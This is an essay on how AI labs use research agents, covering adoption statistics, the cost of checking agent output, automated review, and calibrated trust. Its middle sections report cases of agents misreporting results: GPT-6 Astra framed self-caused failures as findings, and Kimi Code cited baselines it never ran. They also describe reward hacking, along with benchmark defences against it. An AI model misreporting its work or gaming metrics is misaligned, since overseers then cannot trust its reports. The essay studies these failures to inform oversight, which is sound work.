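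The words "under human direction" make OpenAI's goal easier to reach, because the intern can meet the definition even if people choose the question and step in when it goes wrong. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at researchers' requests, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half still needed at least one human intervention.

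The median researcher at OpenAI used agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. Adoption is uneven even within the organization that builds the agents. Some of the difference may come from people's jobs, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including project managers and people who maintain infrastructure.

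OpenAI also used Epoch AI's catalogue, but it classified the tokens that its agents produced instead of rating each task. In January most of the tokens went into research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total. Token counts are a poor measure of planning, because an agent can recommend abandoning a project in one sentence but may need thousands of lines to build a data pipeline. OpenAI's breakdown therefore can't confirm or contradict Anthropic's 26 percent.

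Some of the best evidence of adoption at OpenAI comes from how researchers get technical help, rather than from token use. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, they didn't take them to another channel staffed by people. They seem to have started asking agents first, which suggests that they now depend on agents for help that colleagues used to give.

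### What six agent-hours and three agent-days have in common

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. These two ratios are not enough to conclude that Anthropic uses agents twice as heavily as OpenAI.

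The two ratios can't be used to rank Anthropic and OpenAI because they count different agents and different kinds of employees. Anthropic's ratio covers only interactive agents and comes from a study of the whole company, where agents also help close sales and process contracts. OpenAI's ratio covers its research organization and most of the agents used there.

Neither ratio measures how much human labor the agents replace. OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as one workday, so an agent that runs for 24 hours counts as three workdays. A researcher who kept one agent running day and night would almost match the company's average of 3.1, whether the agent solved a hard problem or spent the night retrying a failed test. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

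Changes within one lab are more informative, if the lab measures them the same way each time. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. Less than three months later, they ran for about three times as many. Even if an agent's hour is worth much less than a person's, researchers were clearly giving agents far more to do.

### Labs beside ordinary firms

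Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work, while generative AI took up at most 3.5 percent of Americans' work hours in the figures that Narayanan cites. The share of work is a better comparison than whether a firm uses AI at all, because a company with one chatbot subscription would count the same as Anthropic.

Part of this gap comes from differing definitions. If an engineer spends an afternoon on a bug and asks Claude about it for five minutes, the whole afternoon may count as work done with Claude, but only five minutes as time spent using it. Occupation matters too, since programmers have far more use for a coding agent than nurses or cooks. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain all of a gap this wide. Anthropic's technical staff do seem to use AI for much more of their work than the average employee elsewhere.

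The gap looks much smaller when labs are compared with people who already use the same tool. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is half of a 40-hour week, close to what Anthropic's own staff reported in August 2025. But the average mostly reflects people who kept using Claude Code, because a programmer who tried it once and gave up hardly affects the average. Labs may be ahead more because so many of their staff use agents than because each user relies on them more.

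By another measure, ordinary firms seem to be ahead of the labs. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that 77 percent of companies' use of Claude followed automation patterns, often with full delegation of a task. Weeks earlier, most of Anthropic's staff had said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

The two percentages have different denominators. Bloomberg's figure is a share of the requests that companies' software sends to Claude. If a bank's software uses Claude only to sort customers' emails, all of the bank's requests may count as automated, even though its employees do everything else by hand. Anthropic's figure is a share of all of an employee's work, including the parts for which nobody would use AI.

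The volume of code has risen steeply outside the labs, so it doesn't clearly separate them from other organizations either. GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software, recorded roughly one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic notes, it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. That is a fourteenfold increase, compared with Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines per engineer. GitHub's total also grows when more people join or when programs save changes automatically, so it doesn't show that programmers elsewhere have overtaken Anthropic's.

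## Checking code and experiments that AI produced

At the leading labs, agents now run for several hours for every hour that an employee works, and someone has to check which of their output is correct. Much of this checking is routine for code. Engineers write tests that run the code on known inputs and compare the output with known answers. Some faults, such as crashes, are even easier to see. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text, and Claude tried one setting after another until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. The engineer could check the fix without following Claude's reasoning, because the jobs either ran or crashed.

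Researchers don't know the answer to an experiment in advance, and its code can do exactly what the programmer intended and still measure the wrong thing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case from Epoch AI, which gave models tasks from its own work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text they can produce, too low. As a result, the model under test returned no answer in 22 percent of the runs. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

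Someone who reviewed only the code would have seen a normal-looking number where they expected one. To find the mistake, a reviewer had to know roughly how much text the models needed, or look at the raw output and ask why so much was blank. Checking an experiment therefore takes knowledge of the subject as well as the program.

### How experiments go wrong without an error message

Suppose an agent tests Beam's fading correction against last year's training recipe instead of the current one. The new version wins, but part of the gain comes from other improvements the lab made in the meantime. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 papers and found that all three tended to choose outdated baselines, even when their own papers mentioned newer methods. A reviewer can catch this by asking what the lab would otherwise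 use, and whether both methods got the same data, computing power and tuning. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe an agent that checked its own work this way. It gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the main claim of its draft.

A model can also do well because it has already seen the test. Many test questions are online, so an agent that gathers new training data may include some without noticing. The model then gets credit for remembering answers it couldn't have worked out. Labs can search the training data for overlaps with the test, and they can keep another test where the agent can't read it. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden tests for its benchmark of 36 research and engineering tasks. Agents get a script that scores their work as they go, but their final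 score comes from inputs they never see.

Even with hidden inputs, an agent can game the metric, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent that has to make a training program faster could make it do less training. In the machine learning tasks, Xu and colleagues record a score only if the result passes a correctness check. They also take a digital fingerprint of files that should stay the same, and an agent that alters one gets zero. While building the benchmark, they had another agent look for shortcuts, then repaired or dropped any task it could solve without a real improvement. They still check the records of each run for new tricks and close the gaps they find.

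Luck is harder to rule out when agents make experiments cheap. Because of the noise between runs, say a useless change has a 5 percent chance of looking like an improvement. If an agent tries twenty useless changes, the chance that at least one of them looks good is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

An agent might test twenty ideas overnight and report only the winner, which may have won by chance. A person who tests two ideas a week rarely has this problem. The remedy is to repeat the winning run from other random starting points and report every attempt. Xu and colleagues ran each model three times on each task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the best of its three runs on each task averaged 0.53, so reporting only those would have raised its score by almost half.

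Finally, a sound experiment can be reported wrongly. Zhang and colleagues compared their agents' papers with the code, logs and result files, and found mismatches in 5 percent of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31 percent of those by Claude Code and 77 percent of those by Moonshot's Kimi Code. Some papers gave numbers that differed from the recorded results, and others described components that the code didn't contain. Kimi Code sometimes reported baselines that it had never run. A script that regenerates every number from the raw output catches most of these errors, and agents can do this kind of checking themselves. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm the results. Anthropic notes that AI systems' scores on it rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. But a faithful rerun also repeats any fault in the experiment,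 so rerunning GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment would have produced the same blank answers.

### When checking uses up the time that delegation saves

A simple model shows how much these checks matter to a lab that delegates a task to an agent:

expected hours = specifying + checking + chance of failure × cost of redoing

Take a task that an engineer could do in 8 hours. Writing instructions for an agent takes half an hour. The agent succeeds 70 percent of the time, and when it fails the engineer spends 8 hours redoing the task. If checking takes 1.5 hours, the expected total is

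0.5 + 1.5 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 hours

This is a little more than half the time the engineer would need alone. If checking takes 5 hours, the total is

0.5 + 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.9 hours

and the gain vanishes, although the agent is exactly as capable as before.

A success rate of 70 percent is realistic for hard tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections. A session with a fault that neither the user nor the judge noticed would still count as a success.

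The formula so far assumes that the engineer finds every fault. Suppose instead that the 1.5-hour check misses 20 percent of them, and that each missed fault later costs 40 hours. Of every 100 tasks, the agent fails at 30. The engineer catches 24 of these failures and misses 6, so the expected total per task is

0.5 + 1.5 + 0.24 × 8 + 0.06 × 40 = 6.32 hours

The missed faults now cost more than the ones the engineer catches, although there are only a quarter as many.

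A more careful check can take more time than it saves. Even if the 5-hour check caught everything, the total would still be 7.9 hours, because the extra 3.5 hours of checking would prevent only about 1.9 hours of expected damage. The longer check saves time overall once a missed fault wastes more than about 66 hours. A lab should therefore check small experiments lightly and thoroughly check changes that go into the main training run, where mistakes do the most damage.

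Skipping the check is even worse, because it raises the expected total to 12.5 hours when the agent succeeds 70 percent of the time. If only the success rate changed, the agent would have to succeed about 94 percent of the time before the engineer saved time by not checking. If a missed fault wasted 400 hours, the agent would have to succeed more than 99.5 percent of the time.

A better model therefore doesn't immediately free people from checking. If the success rate rises from 70 to 90 percent, the total falls from 6.32 to 3.44 hours, but checking still takes 1.5 hours, so its share rises from 24 to 44 percent. The normal-technology view predicts that people will spend a growing share of their time on review. This calculation implies the same even for a perfectly organized lab, at least until its agents become reliable enough to work unchecked. An increase in the share of time spent on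 review is thus weak evidence that a lab is having trouble reorganizing.

Real tasks differ from the model in several ways. Engineers also make mistakes, so the model makes doing the work by hand look better than it is. They can do something else while the agent works, and a failed attempt may need only a small correction. On the other hand, the model leaves out the agent's computing costs and assumes that the engineer knows the success rate, which nobody knows yet for a new AI system or an unfamiliar kind of task.

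### When a program can do the checking

Checking takes the least effort when a program can do it. Anthropic repeats the speed test that Clark cites each time it releases a model. Claude has to make a training program run faster, and the program must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and nobody has to read the attempts in between. Within a year, its average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times.

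Anthropic warns against relying on the 52-fold figure, because the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It also says the result isn't a real-world training speedup. It considers comparisons between models, or between a model and a person, more informative when they use the same code. On the same code, Claude went from slightly below a skilled person's fourfold speedup to far above it. The test gives little evidence about whether Claude would have chosen the right program to speed up.

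Anthropic's project on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, gave the agents much more freedom, but it too had a fixed score. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did alone, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when it trained on correct answers. The score is the share of this gap that a method recovers:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

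Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. This shows that a lab with a reliable score can buy a lot of progress on it for less than many researchers earn in two months. It doesn't show that agents make more progress per hour than people, because the agents had about ten times as many hours if the two researchers worked ordinary 40-hour weeks.

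The poor transfer to full-scale models suggests that a score can be perfectly accurate for small models and still be a poor guide to large ones. An automatic score can make thousands of small attempts easy to check, but a lab still has to run the method at a larger scale to find out whether it works there. That run takes little of anyone's time but far more computing power.

### When experts have to judge the result

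Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions that have no such score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, GPU time and open access to the web, but couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

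The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Both scores were clear rejections, but the engineering wasn't the reason. The agents repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments, fetched outside reviews by email, and overcame all but one technical obstacle without human help. Nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

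The problem was the agents' choice of experiments. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the tests failed. They then built their papers around negative results. One grader, Viet Nguyen, wrote that it was "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed attempts that no useful signal existed. Each agent stopped with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

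False negatives like these may be more dangerous to a lab than exaggerated successes. A lab usually follows a false success with a larger experiment, which has a good chance of exposing the error, but after a false failure it stops the work and has little reason to look again. The cost model leaves this out because it counts hours spent on repairs, and a discarded good idea adds none. Owen's interviewee who worried about agents reporting failed methods foresaw this problem.

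Looking for cheating wouldn't have helped, because Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the agents' logs and code. If anything, the agents were diligent about dropping attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had their own approaches in mind, knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, reproduced nearly all of the same failures, so they weren't peculiar to one model. Both companies have released stronger models since. The time spent grading matters as much as the grades for estimating how much work checking takes. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because proper grading takes days of work by people who know the exact question. In a lab, these people would otherwise be doing the research.

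Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test, ResearchArena, which gave Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code 13 computer-science topics and three attempts at each. An automated reviewer scored only the manuscripts, AI agents scored them again with access to the code and logs, and two of the researchers inspected every paper together with its files. In the manuscript-only review, Claude Code averaged 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the typical human submission to ICLR, another leading conference (5.42). When reviewers could see the code and logs, average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.86 for Kimi Code and 0.42 for Codex. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference.

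Half of the papers rested on too little evidence, such as one small dataset, one model size or one random starting point. In about a quarter, the agent departed from its plan, for example by skipping a comparison it had promised. Codex rarely misreported anything, but 41 percent of its papers had too little evidence, often because it described them as pilot studies. Claude Code ran fuller experiments but misreported more of them. A lab that changes models may therefore have to change what its reviewers look for. When Codex repeated eight of the topics with more computing power, on much faster chips, its average score fell slightly.

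The models in ResearchArena date from early 2026, and the misreporting rates may well have fallen since. The imbalance between the cost of producing a paper and the work of checking it will be harder to remove. An agent's paper cost about $9 to produce, and two researchers then had to inspect it.

Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own work. In the October round (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), six models tried 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because a person still has to find and fix every mistake. In the cost model's terms, almost every task fails, but redoing it takes less work than starting from nothing.

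The November round included stronger models, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's index of general ability. A lab therefore can't tell from benchmark scores how much checking a new model's work will need.

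Epoch AI's staff now use AI for basic chart-making in their daily work. Epoch AI dropped this task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. A person can judge a simple chart in seconds, so occasional failures are tolerable. A research plan would take much longer to check, even at the same failure rate.

### Letting AI review AI

If checking AI's work takes a lot of people's time, the obvious remedy is to have AI do it. At Anthropic, Claude automatically reviews every proposed change to the codebase for bugs, security flaws and other defects before the change can be merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on its past code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website.

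Catching a third is better than it sounds, because all of these bugs had already slipped past Anthropic's engineers and whatever tests they ran. If the automated reviewer also catches a third of the faults that the engineer in the cost model misses, the share of missed faults falls from 20 to about 13 percent, and the expected total drops from 6.32 to 5.68 hours without any extra human work.

If the automated reviewer replaced the engineer's check and caught only a third of all faults, the expected total would be 9.3 hours, more than the 8 hours the engineer would need without an agent. The reviewer probably catches a larger share of ordinary faults than of those that had already escaped people, but Anthropic's analysis doesn't show how large. The 9.3 hours also exclude the time needed to dismiss false alarms. And an analysis of website incidents includes only faults that somebody eventually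 noticed. It would miss an experiment with a badly chosen baseline, because that doesn't take a website down.

Automated review of research has a weaker record. Zhang and colleagues tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the tool that had scored their manuscripts, on 200 papers that people had submitted to ICLR. Human reviewers scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones on average, but the tool scored them only 0.25 points higher. Zhang and colleagues judged from the text of its reviews that it would have accepted 76 percent of the accepted papers and 52 percent of the rejected ones. A lab that used the tool to screen results would let through about half of the work it should stop. The tool's reviews also treated honesty about negative results as a strength, which human reviewers wouldn't have done.

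In the shadow evaluations, the same tool recommended accepting early drafts while the other reviewers were far more critical. Both agents gave its favorable verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. A person under pressure to finish might do the same, so a lab has reason to decide which reviewer counts before anyone sees the reviews.

Each agent could also send its draft to a separate agent that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For example, it noted that the personas paper tested hand-picked traits, which it called "the friendliest possible case". But it listed the serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the writing agents treated them all alike. They narrowed their claims and added caveats when they should have designed a better experiment, so the work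 hardly improved.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if models judge research better than they produce it, labs could use those judgments to train better researchers. But they can't tell how good the judgments were, because both papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. A proper test would include both good and bad work. The ICLR test did this with human papers, and the tool did poorly.

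Models may also be poor judges of their own work. In Epoch AI's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A lab can have one company's model review the work of another company's model, but models trained on similar data may miss some of the same errors.

Some evidence suggests that a model could catch a misguided experiment before it finishes. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher could have made a better decision. In 127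 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of moment they are in, so someone who always took the model's advice would give up many good decisions along with the bad ones.

### Whether labs check more cheaply than other firms

Labs have an advantage when they can answer a question by measurement. Many of their questions concern loss, speed or compute efficiency, and they already have the baselines and small models needed to measure them. A bank can test whether its payment software adds up correctly, but it can't quickly measure whether a new kind of loan is a good idea. A lab can also check whether luck played a part in a result by repeating the experiment overnight from a different random start, while a hospital can't repeat a treatment on the same patient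 to find out.

Labs can also spread the time spent building an automatic check over far more work. If a reliable test takes 40 hours to build and agents make 400 attempts at the same goal, the test adds six minutes to each attempt. A company with a single task of that kind would spend all 40 hours on that task, so checking by hand would be faster. Anthropic has used its speed test on one model after another, and labs run many similar experiments, which suits this approach.

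Open-ended research is harder to check than ordinary software. A bank's programmers can usually check a feature against a written description of what it should do, but a researcher with a surprising result has to work out whether it is a discovery or a mistake. Few people can do this for a given question, and labs need the same people to choose the next experiments, so checking takes them away from that work even before a queue for human review forms. Repeating experiments to rule out luck is also expensive. Three random starts use three times as much computing power as one, and a lab could hardly afford to repeat its main training run.

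Missed faults can also do more damage in a lab than in other businesses. A mistaken result that enters a lab's baseline can distort every later comparison with it, and no customer is likely to notice, whereas a bank's customers complain when its app shows the wrong balance.

How much easy checking speeds up a lab depends on how much of the lab's work has a trustworthy score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-specified measures. If most of the work is like the speed test, labs can check most of what their agents do with far less effort than a bank or hospital would need. If the important decisions are more like the two NeurIPS questions, each one will take days of expert time, and making experiments easier to produce will only give the experts more to read.

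## When researchers trust AI with their work

Nobody at a lab has time to check everything agents produce, so researchers decide task by task how far to rely on them. Trust is the rule they use to decide. A researcher might use an agent's plotting scripts without reading them but rerun any experiment whose result could change the training recipe. They might then tighten or relax the rule after seeing how the agent's work turns out.

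Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examined the same decision in cockpits and factories decades ago. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and called neglecting or underusing it "disuse". *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A researcher over-relies on an agent by accepting its report that an idea failed without checking whether the code was right, and under-relies on it by spending a day on a routine script that the agent would have written correctly.

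Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose if it fails. They distinguish it from reliance, which is behavior. The labs' usage figures measure reliance, which can differ from trust. A researcher may trust an agent to make a small fix but do it by hand because writing the instructions would take longer, and a researcher with a deadline may use an agent without trusting it much.

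Well-calibrated trust matches what the automation can do and varies with the task and the situation. The engineer testing Beam's fading push might skim the agent's code if it passes the tests, look closely at its choice of baseline, and inspect the experiment if the agent concludes that the idea failed. The engineer would also check more in the week after a new model arrives. Someone who trusts an agent equally to write code, choose baselines and judge results is badly calibrated, even if that level of trust is right on average.

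### How long trust takes to build

A short calculation gives an idea of how much experience a researcher needs. In the earlier example of an 8-hour task, the engineer saves time by not checking only if the agent succeeds at least 94 percent of the time. The engineer doesn't know the success rate and has to infer it from past tasks. If the true rate were exactly 94 percent, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be

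0.94^50 ≈ 0.045

After about 50 successful tasks in a row, then, the engineer can be fairly confident that the rate is higher. If a missed fault would waste 400 hours, the agent has to succeed 99.5 percent of the time, and the engineer needs to see about 600 successes in a row. At two tasks a day, 50 tasks take five weeks and 600 take more than a year. The engineer has to keep checking throughout, and the lab will probably have replaced the model before the year is over. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares AI tools to a kitchen knife that keeps changing shape, weight and edge, so the cook has to relearn it every time.

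Researchers can shorten the wait by drawing on their own experience with the previous model and on their colleagues' experience. A hundred engineers who each delegate two tasks a day will delegate 600 in three days. Pooling their results helps only if the tasks are similar and someone records the failures. Labs are well placed to do this; Anthropic, for example, already scores its staff's coding sessions by difficulty and by model. A firm with a dozen programmers has far fewer tasks to learn from.

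Users of Claude Code seem to extend their trust gradually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude worked before it stopped or someone interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, whereas if only the models' abilities mattered, it would be expected to jump at each model release. Growing trust would explain this, although more ambitious projects and improvements to Claude Code could have had the same effect.

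Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which would mean that people rely on them too little. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, but warns that this estimate isn't directly comparable with its own measure of the autonomy people give models. METR's estimate is also based on a 50 percent success rate, so an engineer who needs 94 percent has good reason to assign shorter tasks or keep watching.

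### What people hand over first

In 2025, Anthropic interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers and found that they mostly delegated work that was easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or dull. The first three criteria make economic sense because easy checks take less time, agents are more likely to succeed at self-contained tasks, and a missed fault in throwaway code does little damage.

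Dullness influenced which tasks people delegated, although it doesn't make an agent more reliable or its mistakes less serious. Respondents said that 44 percent of their Claude-assisted work was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed, and one said they were less likely to use Claude for a task that excited them. Researchers may therefore delegate tedious checks too readily and hold on to interesting problems for too long. If people keep a task for themselves, that is weak evidence that Claude would do it badly.

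Many of the interviewees started with simple tasks and moved on to harder ones. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes, then for routes with an unfamiliar last mile, and finally for the daily commute, accepting its detours without question. The same engineer at first asked Claude for database queries in an unfamiliar language, but not for code in a familiar one. Lee and See cite a study in which operators adapting to new technology based their trust first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology worked, and finally on faith.

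People need the most help with unfamiliar work, but they are also worst at spotting mistakes in it. For that reason, some Anthropic staff kept to familiar work when using Claude. A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way". The engineer compared it to a proposal from a talented junior engineer and said that only someone with experience would have recognized it as a problem. Other staff used Claude mainly outside their specialty. Most kept high-level design and questions of taste for themselves, though many expected that to change as the models improved.

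Most of the staff said they could fully delegate 0 to 20 percent of their work in 2025, but that figure is less precise than it looks. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire itself, lists five answer bands for the same question about the following year, the lowest being 0 to 20 percent. If the question about current work had the same bands, people who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as people who could delegate a fifth. Respondents also understood "fully delegate" differently. Some may have taken it to mean no checking at all, and others light oversight.

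### How the line has moved since

Anthropic's staff soon began to intervene less in Claude's work. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in an internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. It also reported that by May 2026, the rate at which staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude had been falling steadily for a year, even on open-ended work.

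Fewer interventions can mean that the work is better or that people are paying less attention. The rising success rate suggests better work, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because in the May figures a session counted as a success only if Claude needed no corrections. Engineers who stopped noticing mistakes could also have raised the rate.

Researchers' trust in AI to do whole research tasks also seems to have grown quickly, since Claude led a rising share of Anthropic's research in 2026. But people still supervised that work. OpenAI was giving its agents more to do as well, though its researchers often had to step in during longer tasks.

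Developers elsewhere set similar limits on their trust in AI. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48 percent of about 14,300 respondents said they trusted AI's output when they could easily verify it. Another 16 percent trusted it only for low-risk tasks, 12 percent didn't trust it for most of their work, and 7 percent trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67 percent of those who developed with AI used it to write code in familiar areas, but only 20 percent used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

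The increase Stack Overflow reports, from 31 percent of developers with some trust in AI in 2025 to more than 87 percent, may reflect a change in the answer options. The new options let people say they trusted AI under certain conditions, so a developer who checks everything could choose one without having become more trusting.

People in other occupations seem to accept most of what AI gives them. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports that workers used 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor revisions. The outputs may have been good, or workers may not have checked them closely enough to find the faults.

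Lab staff and outside developers thus apply similar criteria, as the normal-technology view would predict. The labs may still revise their criteria faster, because their staff delegate more and get new models earlier. The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't show whether the labs do.

### Whether experts trust AI sooner

Whether experts are more likely to trust AI depends on what they are expert in. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) says that experienced developers typically show the highest rate of distrust. People with more practice using AI tend to trust it more. In the 2025 survey, 49 percent of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30 percent of weekly users. This doesn't prove that practice builds trust, because people who distrust a tool are less likely to use it every day.

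Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom but also interrupt it more. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. New users interrupted Claude in 5 percent of its turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt, but once they let Claude run, they have to watch for trouble and step in. Disappointed users will have left before reaching 750 sessions, so those who remain are not typical, but their higher rate of interruptions suggests that they don't trust Claude blindly.

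An older experiment that Lee and See describe also had a surprising result. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53 percent of its failures, compared with 19 percent for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

Users' expertise matters as well. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude rated users' expertise in their task. An instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions, while one from an expert led to about 12. Much of this gap comes from differences in the work novices and experts do. After adjusting for the kind and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9 percent more actions, or about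 41 percent more from bottom to top.

Experts may get more out of each instruction because they write clearer ones, not because they trust Claude more. Novices achieved what they wanted, with firm evidence such as passing tests, in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at intermediate level and above. Claude judged both expertise and outcomes from the same transcripts, so a well-run session could raise both ratings.

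Lab researchers usually know their subject and have used the tools heavily. They will probably let agents run sooner than most people would on familiar, testable work, and hold back where they have learned to expect subtle faults. Their trust would then be more selective than other people's, and so closer to well calibrated than if they simply trusted agents earlier or later on everything.

### Whether to take a model's advice on what to try next

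Research taste is one of the last things that Anthropic's staff want to delegate, and it is difficult to measure. The company's next-step test, in which a separate Claude compared models' suggestions with researchers' own choices, comes closest to measuring it. The test used sessions from January to March 2026 about problems such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. At the 129 moments when a researcher took a detour, Anthropic's best model as of November 2025 won 51 percent of comparisons, and its best model as of April 2026 won 64 percent.

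The improvement is more informative than either percentage because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

The 64 percent doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than the researchers, because a colleague's suggestion might also have done well against a detour. The models won only about 20 percent of the comparisons with strong moves, which suggests that the judge wasn't simply favoring other Claude models. But that figure also reflects how Anthropic selected the moments, since almost any alternative to a strong move will tend to look worse.

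Together the two figures give a rough idea of when it would make sense to follow the model every time. If a share q of a researcher's decisions are detours, the model's suggestion wins more than half the time only if

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) > 0.5

which requires q to be above about 68 percent. A researcher who goes wrong in two of every three decisions should let the model choose. Most researchers presumably do better than that, and they would gain more by asking for a suggestion and deciding whether to take it. The calculation counts wins and ignores their size, so it would change if the model's good suggestions saved weeks and its bad ones cost an hour.

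The judge also had to guess how the model's suggestion would have turned out, because nobody had tried it. It could see only where the researcher's choice led. A plausible idea could still have won even if it would have failed for some obscure reason.

Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a chain of such decisions, and calls the result an early signal. This is good evidence that models are getting better at one part of taste, which is recognizing when an investigation is going wrong and proposing something else. But in every session, a person had already decided the problem was worth investigating. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would have chosen to improve Beam's router over a hundred other things, or known when to abandon a whole line of work.

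### Losing the skill needed to check

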